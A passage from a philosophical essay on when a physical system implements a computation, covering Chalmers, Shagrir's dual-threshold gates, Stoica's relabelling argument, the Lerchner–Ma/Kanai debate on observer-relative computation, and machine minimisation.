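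Mallah is more willing to let idle parts matter. A part at rest still obeys the laws of motion, he says, so there are facts about what it would do if something pushed it. He also argues that losing spare machinery need not change much. If a computer does real work on its usual input and would halt on any other, it carries out a computation closely related to the original, and perhaps has the same experience. This argument doesn't apply to Olympia when her chains are broken, because her arm never uses the contents of one trough to decide what to do to another.

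### A recording, a lookup table and HashLife

Suppose someone films every neuron in a brain and replays the film. The images go through the right states in the right order. But if we blot out a neuron in one frame, the next frame stays the same, whereas in the brain other neurons might have fired differently. In *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007), Mallah concludes that a system that only replays a movie implements no interesting computation. Replaying the activity in real neurons wouldn't help. Maudlin discusses a story by Arnold Zuboff in which someone cuts the connections between neurons and a cartridge stimulates each neuron at the right moment. Neuron B would then fire even if neuron A hadn't.

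Mallah also considers a working computer with a monitor attached. The monitor has a script of the expected states and would correct the computer if it departed from the script, but it never has to act. The whole system could only have followed the script, so it seems to fail the counterfactual test, as the film does. Mallah leaves the monitor out of the decoding and treats its signals as inputs. The computer inside still has the right dynamics, so an outsider could miss a genuine run by including too much of the machine in her decoding.

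Whether a lookup table passes depends on what it lists. A table might give an output for every sequence of inputs a person could receive. Chalmers thought that if states were single labels, an infinite table of this kind would implement any automaton with the same behaviour, and it troubled him that the table might then be as conscious as a person. Treating the brain as many separate parts avoids this, because the table's only internal state is its place in the list. Kanai and Ma first proposed a theory based only on a system's inputs and outputs, which made such a table equivalent to the system it copied, but they now require the internal mechanisms to match as well.

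But suppose we build the ten-part machine from ten memory cells and a table with 1,024 rows, one for each state. At every tick, the machine reads the row for its current state and writes that row's ten values back into the cells. If we change one cell, the others respond as they should, so the machine meets all 10,240 requirements. The machine satisfies Chalmers's definition, although it might not satisfy the clause he suggests about uniform mechanisms. It reads only one row at a time, which raises Maudlin's question again of whether erasing the unread rows would matter. Such a table would be too large to build for anything like a brain, since every added cell doubles the number of rows.

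HashLife is a practical program that uses both calculation and stored results to run Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The blog essay *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* notes that Life can carry out any computation, so some pattern in it would contain a self-aware creature if any simulation could. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so an 8-by-8 square determines its central 4-by-4 square two steps later. HashLife calculates this result once and stores it, then reuses it when the same 8-by-8 square appears again, skipping the intermediate step. It does the same with larger squares and longer jumps, so different areas of the grid can be at different time steps.

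Unlike a recording, HashLife computes the right future for any starting pattern, so it implements a rule that jumps many steps at once. Where it reuses an answer, it has no physical states for the steps in between, so by Chalmers's definition it doesn't implement the one-step rule there. The uneven timing is less of a problem, because Mallah allows different parts of a computation to advance without a shared clock. HashLife also stores identical squares only once, so two distant cells can share a piece of memory. This breaks Chalmers's requirement that each part have its own region. He knew the requirement might be too strict, since ordinary computers also move data around in memory, and he left open how to relax it.

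These gaps might not remove much from a creature's life. A square large enough to contain the creature would rarely repeat exactly, so HashLife would have to work out most of its history at that scale from smaller stored pieces. The essay also describes a limiting case, in which we can prove that a simulated universe runs down to a known equilibrium and so replace its starting state directly with its final state. It says this differs from HashLife only in degree. But HashLife's stored result for a creature in the middle of a thought depends on what the creature is thinking, and changing a few cells in its brain could change that result. Jumping straight to equilibrium would give the same result even if the creature had never existed.

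## When one device carries out several computations

Chalmers's conditions rule out the rock, but a working computer can still satisfy them for more than one computation. *The indeterminacy of computation*, by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, argues that a physical system's dynamics don't determine which function it computes, except in special cases.

### One gate, two truth tables

The same logic gate can compute two different functions, depending on which voltage represents 1. Consider a gate with two inputs whose output voltage is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise. If high means 1 and low means 0, this is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0 and low means 1, it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

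| Input voltages | Output voltage | High means 1 (AND) | High means 0 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The same swap works for a whole circuit. If an observer inverts her reading of every wire, each AND gate becomes an OR gate and vice versa. An inverter, whose output is the opposite of its input, stays an inverter. A circuit for "(A and B) or C" becomes a circuit for "(A or B) and C".

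Some circuits compute the same function under both readings. An adder works one column at a time, taking two digits and a carry and returning a digit and a new carry. With every wire inverted, each column still adds correctly. For example, 0 + 0 + 1 = 01 becomes 1 + 1 + 0 = 10. The inverted circuit described earlier returned 13 for 14 and 14 because the carry into the first column is fixed at 0, which becomes an extra 1 under the inverted reading.

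An observer can also label each part separately. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, describes a device with a knob, a switch and a pointer, each with two positions. The pointer moves to its second position for only one of the four settings of the knob and switch. The eight ways to assign 0 and 1 to the positions of the three parts give eight different logical functions, including AND, OR and their negations. No labelling gives exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, because exclusive-or outputs 1 for two of the four input combinations and the device, however labelled, outputs 1 for either one or three.

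In a larger circuit, one gate's output is another's input, so relabelling a wire changes the interpretation of both gates. Bishop and Nasuto accept that a circuit has fewer consistent interpretations as it grows, but say its function still depends on which voltages the observer counts as true.

### New names or a new structure

The AND and OR readings have the same structure under different names. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout a complete record of the circuit under one reading produces the record under the other. The same is true of the two-bit counter.

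Other readings group the physical states differently, so a record of one reading doesn't determine another. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that philosophers usually treat two problems as one. An observer has to choose both how to group physical states into abstract states and what the abstract states mean.

*Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (Williams, 2024) makes a similar distinction, using a memory cell that counts as 1 at or above 0.5 volts and as 0 below that. Swapping the labels 1 and 0 only renames the two groups of voltages. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 volts changes which voltages belong to each group, so a cell at 0.3 volts counts as 1 instead of 0.

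Williams also gives four interpretations of a single step in a computer's memory, in which one bit in each of six bytes changes from 0 to 1. The step could thicken a letter N on a screen, put six capital letters into lower case, add 32 to six numbers, or switch on six true-or-false flags. If the bit were already 1, as it is in the number 97, adding 32 would change the byte, but switching on the flag would not. An observer who saw only this step couldn't tell which rule the machine follows, but one who knew the full dynamics could.

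### Moving the threshold

Shagrir designs devices that can be read as carrying out structurally different computations, depending on where a threshold is set, even when the full dynamics are known. His gates work with three voltage ranges: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5 volts) and high (over 5 volts). Two of the gates, P and S, behave as follows.

| Inputs | Output of P | Output of S |
|---|---|---|
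| both high | high | high |
| one high, one middle | middle | middle |
| both middle | middle | middle |
| one low, one middle or high | middle | low |
| both low | low | low |

If 1 means over 5 volts, P and S are both AND gates. If 1 means over 2.5 volts, P is an OR gate and S is still an AND gate.

An observer can read a row of four P gates as four ANDs or four ORs, but not as AND, OR, AND, OR, because she must use the same threshold for every gate. Shagrir gets that sequence by arranging the gates as S, P, S, P. With the higher threshold, all four gates are ANDs, and with the lower one, they are AND, OR, AND, OR.

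These two computations differ in more than their names. If each gate after the first takes the previous gate's output and one new input, the row has five inputs, with 32 possible combinations. The first computation outputs 1 for only one combination, while the second outputs 1 for 21 of them. Swapping 0 and 1 on some or all of the wires could change the first computation's count from 1 to 31, but never to 21.

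The decoding only compares each wire with a fixed voltage, so it does hardly any of the computing. It also works for every combination of inputs, including those that nobody tries, and each gate has its own place in the device. The row therefore meets Chalmers's conditions under both readings.

A circuit made entirely of S gates carries out the same computation at both thresholds but can be in two different states at once. For example, if both inputs are at 3 volts, the output might also be 3 volts. This counts as 0 and 0 giving 0 at the higher threshold, and as 1 and 1 giving 1 at the lower one. In Mallah's terms, this is one computation with two runs. Shagrir imagines a mind built this way, in which one run experiences seeing a ball that is red all over and the other experiences seeing it blue all over.

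Building a whole mind from such gates is harder than Shagrir suggests, because his third gate can't work as described. He says it computes exclusive-or at the higher threshold and NAND (which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1) at the lower one. Suppose one input is at 7 volts and the other at 3. At the higher threshold only one input counts as 1, so exclusive-or requires an output over 5 volts. At the lower threshold both count as 1, so NAND requires the same output to be under 2.5 volts. An inverter has the same problem with an input of 3 volts, and ordinary computers depend on inverters.

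Four voltage levels would solve this, because each could stand for a different pair of bits, one for each computation. At least one reading would then have to group levels that aren't neighbours, which Shagrir's gates don't require. Each wire would also carry twice as much information, so the machine would resemble two computers that share their wiring.

### Two minds in one machine

Shagrir challenges the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind. If it is, a machine that carries out two such computations should have two minds, or two instances of the same mind with different experiences. He doesn't claim that every object could carry out two such computations, and he admits that he can't prove any machine could, partly because nobody knows which computations would be minds.

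Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter can have more than one mind, as when a powerful future computer runs two AI programs at once. An engineer could normally stop one of those programs and leave the other running. In Shagrir's machine, however, every wire serves both computations, so an engineer couldn't remove one mind without disturbing the other. Shagrir also worries that the extra minds would be deluded and have no effect on anything.

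His companion paper, *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds* (2012), claims that the result undermines the assumption that the mental supervenes on the physical. But the result is consistent with supervenience, because an exact copy of the machine would have both minds too. It does cast doubt on the assumption that the physical facts pick out a single mind. Even if those facts determined everything about the minds in the machine, an outsider who asked which mind was there would have two correct answers.

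Shagrir considers a stricter theory by the philosopher Matthias Scheutz, which takes the grouping of physical states from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory. It allows only computations that are no more complex than the one that captures the system's whole causal structure under that grouping. For gate P, the computation that captures the whole structure is a three-valued function. But any device that computes this function also computes both AND and OR, so the theory allows both. Shagrir objects to adding a requirement that only the computation capturing the whole structure can be a mind, because a person would then have no mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

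Connecting the machine to a body may not settle which computation it performs either. If an arm moves whenever the output is over 2.5 volts, the lower threshold seems to be the right one. But a different arm might move a little for a middle voltage and a lot for a high one. An observer could then count any movement as 1, or only a large movement. She could avoid this choice by defining the computation as specific physical movements, but then a robot with metal arms could never perform the same computation as a human being, or have the same mind. This approach also can't help with a sealed simulation, which isn't connected to a body.

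Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science* that scientists can still single out one computation with the methods they use to confirm physical hypotheses. This helps explain what a brain does. But if a machine really carries out two computations, choosing the one that better explains its behaviour doesn't show that the other has no mind.

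### A program that yields every answer

Stoica makes the broader claim that when a computer works out the answer for one input, it also works out the answers for all the others. His theorem covers any program that keeps its input in memory and runs alongside a clock that never repeats. The stored input prevents runs that start from different inputs from merging, and the clock prevents any run from returning to an earlier state. An input of *n* bits therefore has 2^*n* separate possible histories.

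Stoica chooses two of these histories and exchanges their names at every tick of the clock. If *R* is this relabelling and *F* is the machine's rule, then for every state in these histories,

R(F(s)) = F(R(s)).

The relabelled machine follows the same rule, so an observer can take the final state for one input as the final state for the other. This holds for all the inputs the program might have received, so the argument, unlike Putnam's, doesn't rely on a single history.

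To demonstrate the theorem, Stoica wrote a program that checks whether a set of numbers divides into two groups with equal totals. He illustrates the problem with two friends sharing three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin. The program gives each coin a plus sign if it goes to the first friend and a minus sign if it goes to the second, then adds the values. A total of zero means the division is fair.

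The program checks only the case in which the first friend gets everything, for which the total is 60. A decoding matrix then converts this total into the result for any other division. To move the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin to the second friend, the decoding subtracts twice their combined value, which gives 60 − 2 × 30 = 0, so this division is fair.

The matrix for this division contains −50 and −10, so whoever writes it must already know what the coins are worth. She could use the same values to check the division herself by adding six numbers, and starting from the machine's 60 saves her a few additions at most.

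Stoica considers the objection that the decoding merely undoes the original calculation and repeats it with a different input. He agrees that the matrix is equivalent to doing this, but replies that he applies it as one operation. But combining the steps doesn't remove the computation they require. The combined formula is short here because the program only adds and subtracts. For a more complicated program there may be no short formula, and the obvious way to decode is to read the original input from memory, replace it with the new one and run the program again. Like Moravec's reader, who didn't need the clock, someone decoding this way never uses the machine's answer.

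Stoica accepts that reading out every answer would take time proportional to 2^*n*, so his program isn't a fast way to find a fair division. He already said in the first version of the paper, from June 2023, that extracting the hidden numbers requires "a very expensive computation".

If each state is a single label, Stoica's readings all have the same structure and differ only in the input, but if states have parts, most of his readings don't preserve that structure. To find the decoded total for the coins, an observer must look at the places in memory that hold the total and the six signs. In a larger program, one decoded bit might depend on every bit in memory. Chalmers's requirement that each part have its own region would exclude such readings.

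Stoica rejects this requirement, arguing that it would make universal computers impossible. A universal computer can simulate machines with a different structure from its own. One with only 18 internal states, for example, can simulate machines that have more. But it does this by writing the other machine's state in a separate location on its tape. A version of Chalmers's requirement that let data move around in memory could accept this simulation and still exclude the decoding of the coins.

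### From many readings to many thoughts

Stoica then imagines that the program is part of an AI that comments on its results. A result of seven might remind it of Snow White, and a result of three of D'Artagnan. The comment is part of the computer's final state, so the theorem applies to it too. Some relabelling therefore turns the thought about seven into the thought about three. Stoica holds that all these relabellings are equally valid. He concludes that if a computer can think, it has many different thoughts at once, in separate minds unaware of one another. Even someone who knew the state of every particle in the computer couldn't say which number it was thinking about.

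The circuit of S gates gives this conclusion some support, because a simple threshold reveals each of its two runs. Stoica's relabellings give it much less, because someone would generally have to run the AI on three to decode the thought about three. The thought would then occur in that second run, whether or not it had also occurred in the first.

Stoica extends the theorem to brains, which keep memories and don't return to earlier states. If minds are computations, he argues, each brain has a vast number of minds. Most would be full of contradictions, such as the belief that one lives on the tenth floor of a one-storey house. Consistent minds would be a tiny minority even among those that remembered reading his paper. A reader who finds her own beliefs reasonably consistent should therefore conclude that her mind isn't a computation.

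The June version used what Stoica called an indexical argument, but by December he had put the case in terms of Bayes' theorem. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the mind is a computation and *C* the observation that its beliefs are consistent. Stoica assumes that a mind that isn't a computation would certainly be consistent, which gives

P(H|C) = P(C|H)P(H) / [P(C|H)P(H) + P(not H)].

Suppose the reader starts out giving *H* a 50% probability, and the chance of consistency under *H* is one in a million. She should then lower that probability to about one in a million. Stoica thinks the true figure is far smaller.

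He replies to the objection that natural selection would eliminate such confused minds. One healthy organism could carry all of them, he says, so they would survive with it. He also accepts that a consistent simulated person could follow the same argument and conclude that they weren't a computation, which he calls a false positive.

The tiny probability depends on the further assumption that every relabelling has a mind and that all these minds count equally. A reader's consistent beliefs are evidence against this assumption and the computational theory taken together, so she could keep the theory and give up the assumption. Egan argues against dust theory in a similar way, from the orderliness of our world. A computationalist who agrees with Chalmers about separate parts would expect far fewer minds in each brain, and has no reason to think that most of them would be confused.

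## Whether the remaining choice is between labels or between minds

An observer who swaps the labels 0 and 1 throughout a circuit only renames its states, but one who moves the threshold between 0 and 1 may find a different computation. Two 2026 papers disagree about how much this difference matters. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alexander Lerchner argues that both observers impose symbols on a physical world that contains none. Shuqin Ma and Ryota Kanai reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that observers can name a machine's states however they like, but its behaviour can show that they have grouped those states wrongly.

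### Symbols and the mapmaker

Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that he doesn't present his findings as the company's views. He begins with the usual condition on a decoding and argues that the abstract states in it are concepts. On his account, a person forms the concept "red" by seeing many red things and picking out what the experiences have in common, so concepts exist only in beings that have experiences. A decoding links voltages to concepts, so it must also exist in such a being's mind. Lerchner calls this being the *mapmaker*.

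Lerchner accepts that some physical systems settle into distinct states on their own, as a transistor does when it holds at 5 volts. He calls this *discretisation*. In *alphabetisation*, a mapmaker assigns those states to a finite set of symbols chosen in advance. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but if both voltages count as the same symbol, nothing has happened in the computation. Lerchner infers that the steps of a computation depend on the mapmaker's rules and not on the physics.

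Functionalists usually suppose that physics gives rise to computation, and computation to consciousness. Lerchner's order is physics, consciousness, concepts, and then computation. In this order, computation can't explain how consciousness arises because it comes after consciousness.

A functionalist can reject the claim that abstract states are concepts. When she says the two-bit counter is in state 10, she means it is in whatever state follows 01 and leads to 11. The counter would go through its states in that order even if nobody had a concept of them.

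Lerchner's description of the mapmaker causes him another difficulty. He says that the whole organism's metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states, with no small interpreter in the brain reading its symbols. If so, at least one kind of physical system does this without an outside observer, and he needs to explain why a circuit cannot. He could answer that only something like metabolism can produce experience, but that is a claim about what consciousness requires, and he says his argument doesn't need a theory of consciousness.

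### One sequence of voltages, several readings

Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a series of stable voltages. An observer could read the series as a melody, as the same melody played backwards, or as a stream of market prices. If she divided the voltages more coarsely or finely, she might read the series as noise. Lerchner argues that nothing in the voltages favours any of these readings over the others.

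Beethoven's Fifth Symphony opens with three Gs and an E flat. Suppose the device stays at 3 volts for three ticks and then drops to 1 volt.

| Tick | Voltage | Melody | Price in dollars | Melody backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | G | 40 | E flat |
| 2 | 3 | G | 40 | G |
| 3 | 3 | G | 40 | G |
| 4 | 1 | E flat | 38 | G |

Reading the voltages as the melody or as the prices takes only a fixed translation table. An observer who knows that 3 volts means G and 1 volt means E flat can translate the whole series, and she can turn the melody into the prices by replacing each note name with a price.

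No fixed key gives the backwards melody, because 3 volts would have to mean E flat at the first tick and G at the second. The observer must consult a clock as well as the voltage, so the clock supplies much of the structure, as it does when someone reads a rock as a mind. A fixed key would be enough if the melody never repeated a note. The reading as noise differs in another way, because it changes which voltages are grouped together.

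Lerchner's examples therefore combine changes of name, codes that vary with time, and changes of grouping. His conclusion follows for the changes of name. Bishop and Nasuto give a similar example, in which someone uses a chess program's output to control a strip of coloured lights, with each lamp's colour standing for a piece. They argue that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from how people use it. That is plausible if the question is whether the program is playing chess or lighting a room. But the program goes through the same steps in both cases, and a functionalist thinks those steps are what matters for a mind.

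### Simulated glucose and simulated pain

Lerchner also distinguishes *simulating* a process, which means manipulating physical tokens so that they track it, from *instantiating* it, which means reproducing the physical process itself. A computer that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose. A mechanical heart pumps blood but doesn't release the hormones that a living heart does.

Lerchner also argues that when a computer simulates a person in pain, a logic gate switches because a voltage has crossed a threshold, not because anything hurts. The gate would switch in the same way if the symbols referred to nothing. But a neuron also fires because a voltage has crossed a threshold, and a physiologist can explain the firing without mentioning pain. Lerchner would answer that in the brain, the pain *is* the physical process. A functionalist can say the same about the computer, so the argument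 doesn't favour either side.

Ma and Kanai think the photosynthesis example leaves the question open, because making glucose requires particular chemistry and consciousness may or may not. In their companion paper, Kanai and Ma distinguish duplicating a brain, which means copying its relevant physical make-up, from realising the organisation on which its consciousness depends. They prove that if consciousness depends only on that organisation, any system that realises the organisation has the same conscious properties. They admit that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions, and that the hard question is whether consciousness does depend only on that organisation.

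Bishop and Nasuto propose that instantiation means physical identity. On their account, a storm is a storm because it consists of the right pressure gradients and moving air. But no two storms or brains are physically identical in every respect, so this test also requires someone to say which differences matter.

Bishop and Nasuto think a mind depends on metabolism and self-maintenance, and that living neurons alone are not enough. Nasuto and colleagues built a robot controlled by a culture of rat neurons, and it showed no sign of agency or understanding. But almost any theory would predict this result for a small culture of neurons, so it is weak evidence for their theory in particular.

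### Why a partition can be wrong

Ma and Kanai answer Lerchner by separating three kinds of choice:

- *Labels* are the names that an observer gives to states, such as "1", "G" or "40 dollars".
- *Partitions and interventions* include where the system ends, which physical variables describe it, and what changes someone may make to it as a test.
- *Grain* is the level of detail at which the organisation that matters exists.

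They agree with Lerchner about labels. If consciousness depended on labels, it would depend on an observer, and any theory with that result fails.

The other choices can conflict with the facts. Take a memory cell that settles at either 0 or 5 volts. If it is released at 2 volts, it falls to 0, and if it is released at 3 volts, it rises to 5. One observer calls the lower state "0" and the upper state "1", while another calls them "yes" and "no". They make the same predictions, so no test of the cell can show that either is wrong. A third observer groups all voltages above 1 volt together. Her partition leads her to predict wrongly that a cell released at 2 volts will stay in the same group as a cell at 5 volts, when it actually falls to 0.

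Kanai and Ma include this test in their definition of an *intrinsic partition*, a grouping that belongs to the system itself. Write *a* for an intervention, *T*ₐ for the machine's next step under that intervention, and *F*ₐ for the matching abstract step. Then for every physical state *s*,

d(Tₐ(s)) = Fₐ(d(s)).

This extends the familiar condition on a decoding to machines that someone has interfered with. Kanai and Ma also require that physical causes within the system produce the transitions, and that renaming the variables not change the structure.

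Lerchner could accept everything about the memory cell. He would call its two stable states discretisation and say that the physics doesn't make them symbols. Ma and Kanai don't need them to be symbols, and they allow that some readers may not want to call the resulting organisation "computation". Whether such organisation is enough for a mind matters more than what it is called, and Lerchner's argument about symbols doesn't settle that question.

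### Two criteria and three machines

Ma and Kanai set two criteria for any computational account of consciousness. The first, *system-intrinsic instantiation*, requires the property in question to stay the same under any renaming that preserves the system's structure. A triangle's angles, for example, don't change when someone swaps the x- and y-axes. Being "heads" fails the criterion, because only convention makes one side of a coin heads.

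Their other criterion, *causal-dynamical organisation under intervention*, requires parts that constrain one another and respond in characteristic ways when someone changes them. A strip of two metals reliably bends as it warms, but described simply it has only one variable, so it has no parts to constrain one another. A Hopfield network, a set of connected units that settles into stored patterns, meets both criteria. If someone makes a small change to one unit, the others restore the pattern, and if the change is large enough, the network settles into a different one. Ma and Kanai treat the criteria as necessary but not sufficient, so they don't suggest that the network is conscious.

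Neither a recording nor a lookup table that stores only the network's outputs has this organisation. Kanai and Ma make the comparison exact with a small machine that has two internal bits, *x* and *y*, and an input bit *u*. At each step, the new *x* is the old *y*, and the new *y* is the exclusive-or of the old *x* and *u*. The machine outputs *x*.

Suppose the machine starts with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, and every input is 0. The outputs from step 0 to step 4 are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The lookup table lists the right output for every history of inputs, and the recording repeats the outputs of this one run.

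| Test | Machine | Lookup table | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Make the input 1 at step 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Set *y* to 1 at step 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | no *y* to set | no *y* to set |

An observer could decide that some address in the lookup table stands for *y*, but changing the contents of that address wouldn't affect later outputs the way changing *y* does. Kanai and Ma accept that a table would pass if its builder gave it physical parts that updated like *x* and *y*. They would then regard it as a mechanism that realises the structure, even though it contained a table.

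### Choosing the boundary and the tests

Ma and Kanai acknowledge that their reply is conditional, because a system's own behaviour can determine its grain only after someone has chosen its boundary, its variables and the permitted interventions. They offer no rule for deriving these choices from the system itself.

One of Kanai and Ma's own comparisons shows how much can depend on them. An *unfolded* circuit gives the same outputs as the small machine for a fixed number of steps, but it has a new pair of parts for each step, so *y* at step 1 and *y* at step 2 are different pieces of hardware. Kanai and Ma argue that the circuit therefore has a different structure from the machine. Someone can hold *y* at 1 throughout a run of the machine by clamping one part, but in the circuit they must clamp every copy of *y*.

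But if the rules permit only momentary changes, each at a stated step, every change to the machine has an exact counterpart in the circuit. For example, setting *y* to 1 at step 1 gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 in both. Whether the circuit has the same structure as the machine therefore depends on whether holding a part still counts as one intervention or many. On a theory that ties consciousness to lasting parts that feed back on one another, that choice could determine whether the circuit has a mind.

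Lerchner writes that once someone identifies a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state", a mapmaker has already alphabetised it. Ma and Kanai expect a defender of his view to object that listing the permitted interventions in their tests is also choosing an alphabet. They answer that a choice of interventions, unlike a label, can be wrong about a system, because it predicts effects that may not appear.

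That answer covers only part of the objection, because a claim about what an intervention will do can be false, but a list of permitted interventions is not a claim that could be false. An observer who tests one of Shagrir's S gates with only low and high voltages finds an ordinary AND gate. Someone who also tries middle voltages finds that the gate can be in two different computational states at once. Both observers make true predictions, but only the one who tried middle voltages has found a second run.

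She can't avoid the choice by permitting every physically possible intervention, because then no computer could match a brain. Starving a neuron of oxygen stops it from firing, and no intervention on a memory cell would correspond to this in every detail. The list of permitted interventions must leave out those that don't matter to the mind, so she needs a theory of which ones do. Kanai and Ma say that the system's physical organisation should limit the list, but they don't yet have a general method for extracting the relevant structure from an arbitrary system.

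The objection still doesn't show that every choice is arbitrary. Once the observer has fixed a list, the machine determines the results, and many partitions will fail. Lerchner needs the stronger claim that nothing about the organisation is independent of the observer, and the memory cell is a counterexample.

Ma and Kanai think evidence can guide the remaining choices. For instance, theories of consciousness disagree about whether the front or the back of the cortex matters more, and researchers can compare the theories' predictions with changes in people's experience. This is harder with a sealed simulation. An outsider needs a decoding before she can see what the simulated person says or does, so she would have to rely on a theory that researchers had already tested on brains.

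### What fixes the grain

As Ma and Kanai describe his account, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a computing mechanism processes states according to rules, and that its operation sets the grain by determining which physical states count as the same *digit*. Only the names 0 and 1 are arbitrary. In the memory cell, 2 volts belongs with 0 volts because the cell responds to both in the same way.

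Lerchner replies that a mechanism may have stable states, but only a mapmaker can turn them into an alphabet. Bishop and Nasuto defend him by arguing that if two different machines can carry out the same computation, the computation must be an abstract type, and somebody must decide which machines belong to it. But an abstract type can apply to things without anyone's decision. A stone and a bag of flour can both have a mass of one kilogram even if nobody has weighed them.

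Bishop and Nasuto's better argument is that one mechanism can support several groupings. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski uses natural selection to narrow the choice for living things, arguing that a mechanism's computational function depends on how it helped an organism survive. Bishop and Nasuto answer that selection favours mechanisms that work, and that the same useful mechanism may still fit several computational descriptions. Shagrir's row of gates supports their answer, since its full behaviour is compatible with two thresholds.

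Other accounts choose the grain, or level of detail, at which some quantity is highest. One such quantity is *effective information*. To calculate it, an observer puts the system into each of its states equally often and works out how many bits the next state reveals about the previous one.

For example, suppose that states A, B and C each lead at random to A, B or C, and that D always leads to D. The effective information of the four states is

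2 − ¾ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits.

If she merges A, B and C into one state, the system has two states, each of which always leads to itself, and the effective information rises to 1 bit. The coarser description is better here because the finer one adds only noise.

The two-bit counter gives the opposite result. It has 2 bits of effective information in full detail and 1 bit if she reads only the right-hand digit. In any machine where every state has exactly one predecessor and one successor, the finest description scores highest. If the mind in such a machine depended on a coarser pattern, an outsider using this measure would pick out the machine's individual states instead of that pattern.

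In integrated information theory, the relevant grain is the one at which dividing the system would lose the most information. This can rank grains very differently from effective information. A pair of unconnected memory cells that each flip at every step has 2 bits of effective information, but dividing the pair loses nothing, so its integrated information is zero. Ma and Kanai concede that different measures may lead to different grains in the same system, and that the choice of measure depends partly on what one thinks consciousness is.

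Under the theory's *exclusion postulate*, a system is conscious only at the grain where its integrated information is greatest. A simulated brain at a coarse grain would therefore have no experience of its own if the hardware had more integrated information at a finer grain. Kanai and Ma object that treating the hardware elements as the basic units is itself a choice imposed from outside, because the system's own organisation might be clearer in combinations of those elements. They also leave open whether a system could be conscious at several grains at once. They don't claim that the postulate is false, and they accept that whether a simulation can be conscious may depend on it.

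### What the outsider should look for

If Lerchner is right, an outsider can use a decoding to find out which person the computer simulates and what the simulation represents that person as thinking, but no one in the machine is having those thoughts. She would be reading a map that the programmers made, as she would if she recovered a weather forecast. Even if the machine were conscious because of its physical constitution, Lerchner thinks the algorithm would make no difference, so decoding the program wouldn't tell her what the machine experienced. His claim about the algorithm goes too far even on his own terms. Different programs make different transistors switch at different times, so if experience depends on physical dynamics, changing the program could change the relevant dynamics.

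Piccinini's account would help her find the machine's bits, because the machine's circuits treat a range of voltages as the same digit. It would help her less in finding a simulated neuron, because the circuits handle a 1 the same way whether it is part of the neuron's voltage or its position, and only the program treats the two differently. She would have to work out the program's organisation and then decide which level of it matters to a mind. Someone who accepted integrated information theory would instead compare the physical system at different grains, and might find that no conscious system matches the simulated person.

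On Ma and Kanai's view, two decodings that differ only in their labels for the states can't describe different minds, so she doesn't need to choose between labels. To identify the simulated person, she would need to find how the states are organised and match that to the organisation of a brain, closely enough that any remaining error doesn't affect experience.

Decodings that group states differently need more care, because some groupings are nested. One decoding might describe each simulated neuron by the state of every channel in its membrane, while another gives only its firing rate. If the detailed description determines the rate, the outsider can calculate the second decoding from the first, and both may describe the same mind at different levels of detail. Shagrir's two thresholds aren't nested. A wire at or below 5 volts may or may not be above 2.5 volts, and a wire above 2.5 volts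 may or may not be above 5, so she can't calculate either grouping from the other. If both groupings pass every test and have the organisation of a mind, she may have found two people.

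## Recovering a machine from its behaviour

An outsider who can group a machine's states in two ways may find two people in it. This ambiguity disappears if everyone agrees on the machine's inputs, outputs and starting state. The Myhill–Nerode theorem then implies that exactly one smallest machine produces that behaviour, apart from differences in how its states are named.

### Merging states with the same future

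The theorem concerns machines that read a string of symbols and then output yes or no. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) describes a machine that ends up in different states after reading "bab" and "abb". Its output is the same in both cases whatever symbols follow, so the two states could be merged without changing its behaviour.

The same idea works for machines that give an output at every step. Write out(*x*, *w*) for the output of a machine that starts in state *x* and receives the inputs *w*. States *x* and *y* have the same future if

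out(x, w) = out(y, w)

for every possible *w*, including no input at all. To find the smallest machine, discard every state that the machine can't reach from its starting state, then merge all the states that have the same future.

Merging can produce only one machine, because the list of futures depends only on behaviour. A machine's future after some inputs is what it would output for every possible sequence of further inputs. Two machines with the same complete behaviour therefore have the same list of futures, and merging leaves each with one state per future. No machine with that behaviour could have fewer states, since a single state can't have two futures. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024) proves that every function from input strings to outputs has such a machine, though it may need infinitely many states.

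*Canonical Functionalism* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a device that reports whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s.

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | even |
| b | a | d | even |
| c | d | a | odd |
| d | c | b | odd |

Grouping the states by output gives {a, b} and {c, d}. The next step is to check whether the members of each group go to the same group after each input. After a 0, a and b go to each other, so both stay in their group. After a 1, they go to c and d, both in the other group. States c and d also match each other in this way, so neither group needs splitting, and the device behaves like one with only two states.

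| Merged state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = {a, b} | E | O | even |
| O = {c, d} | O | E | odd |

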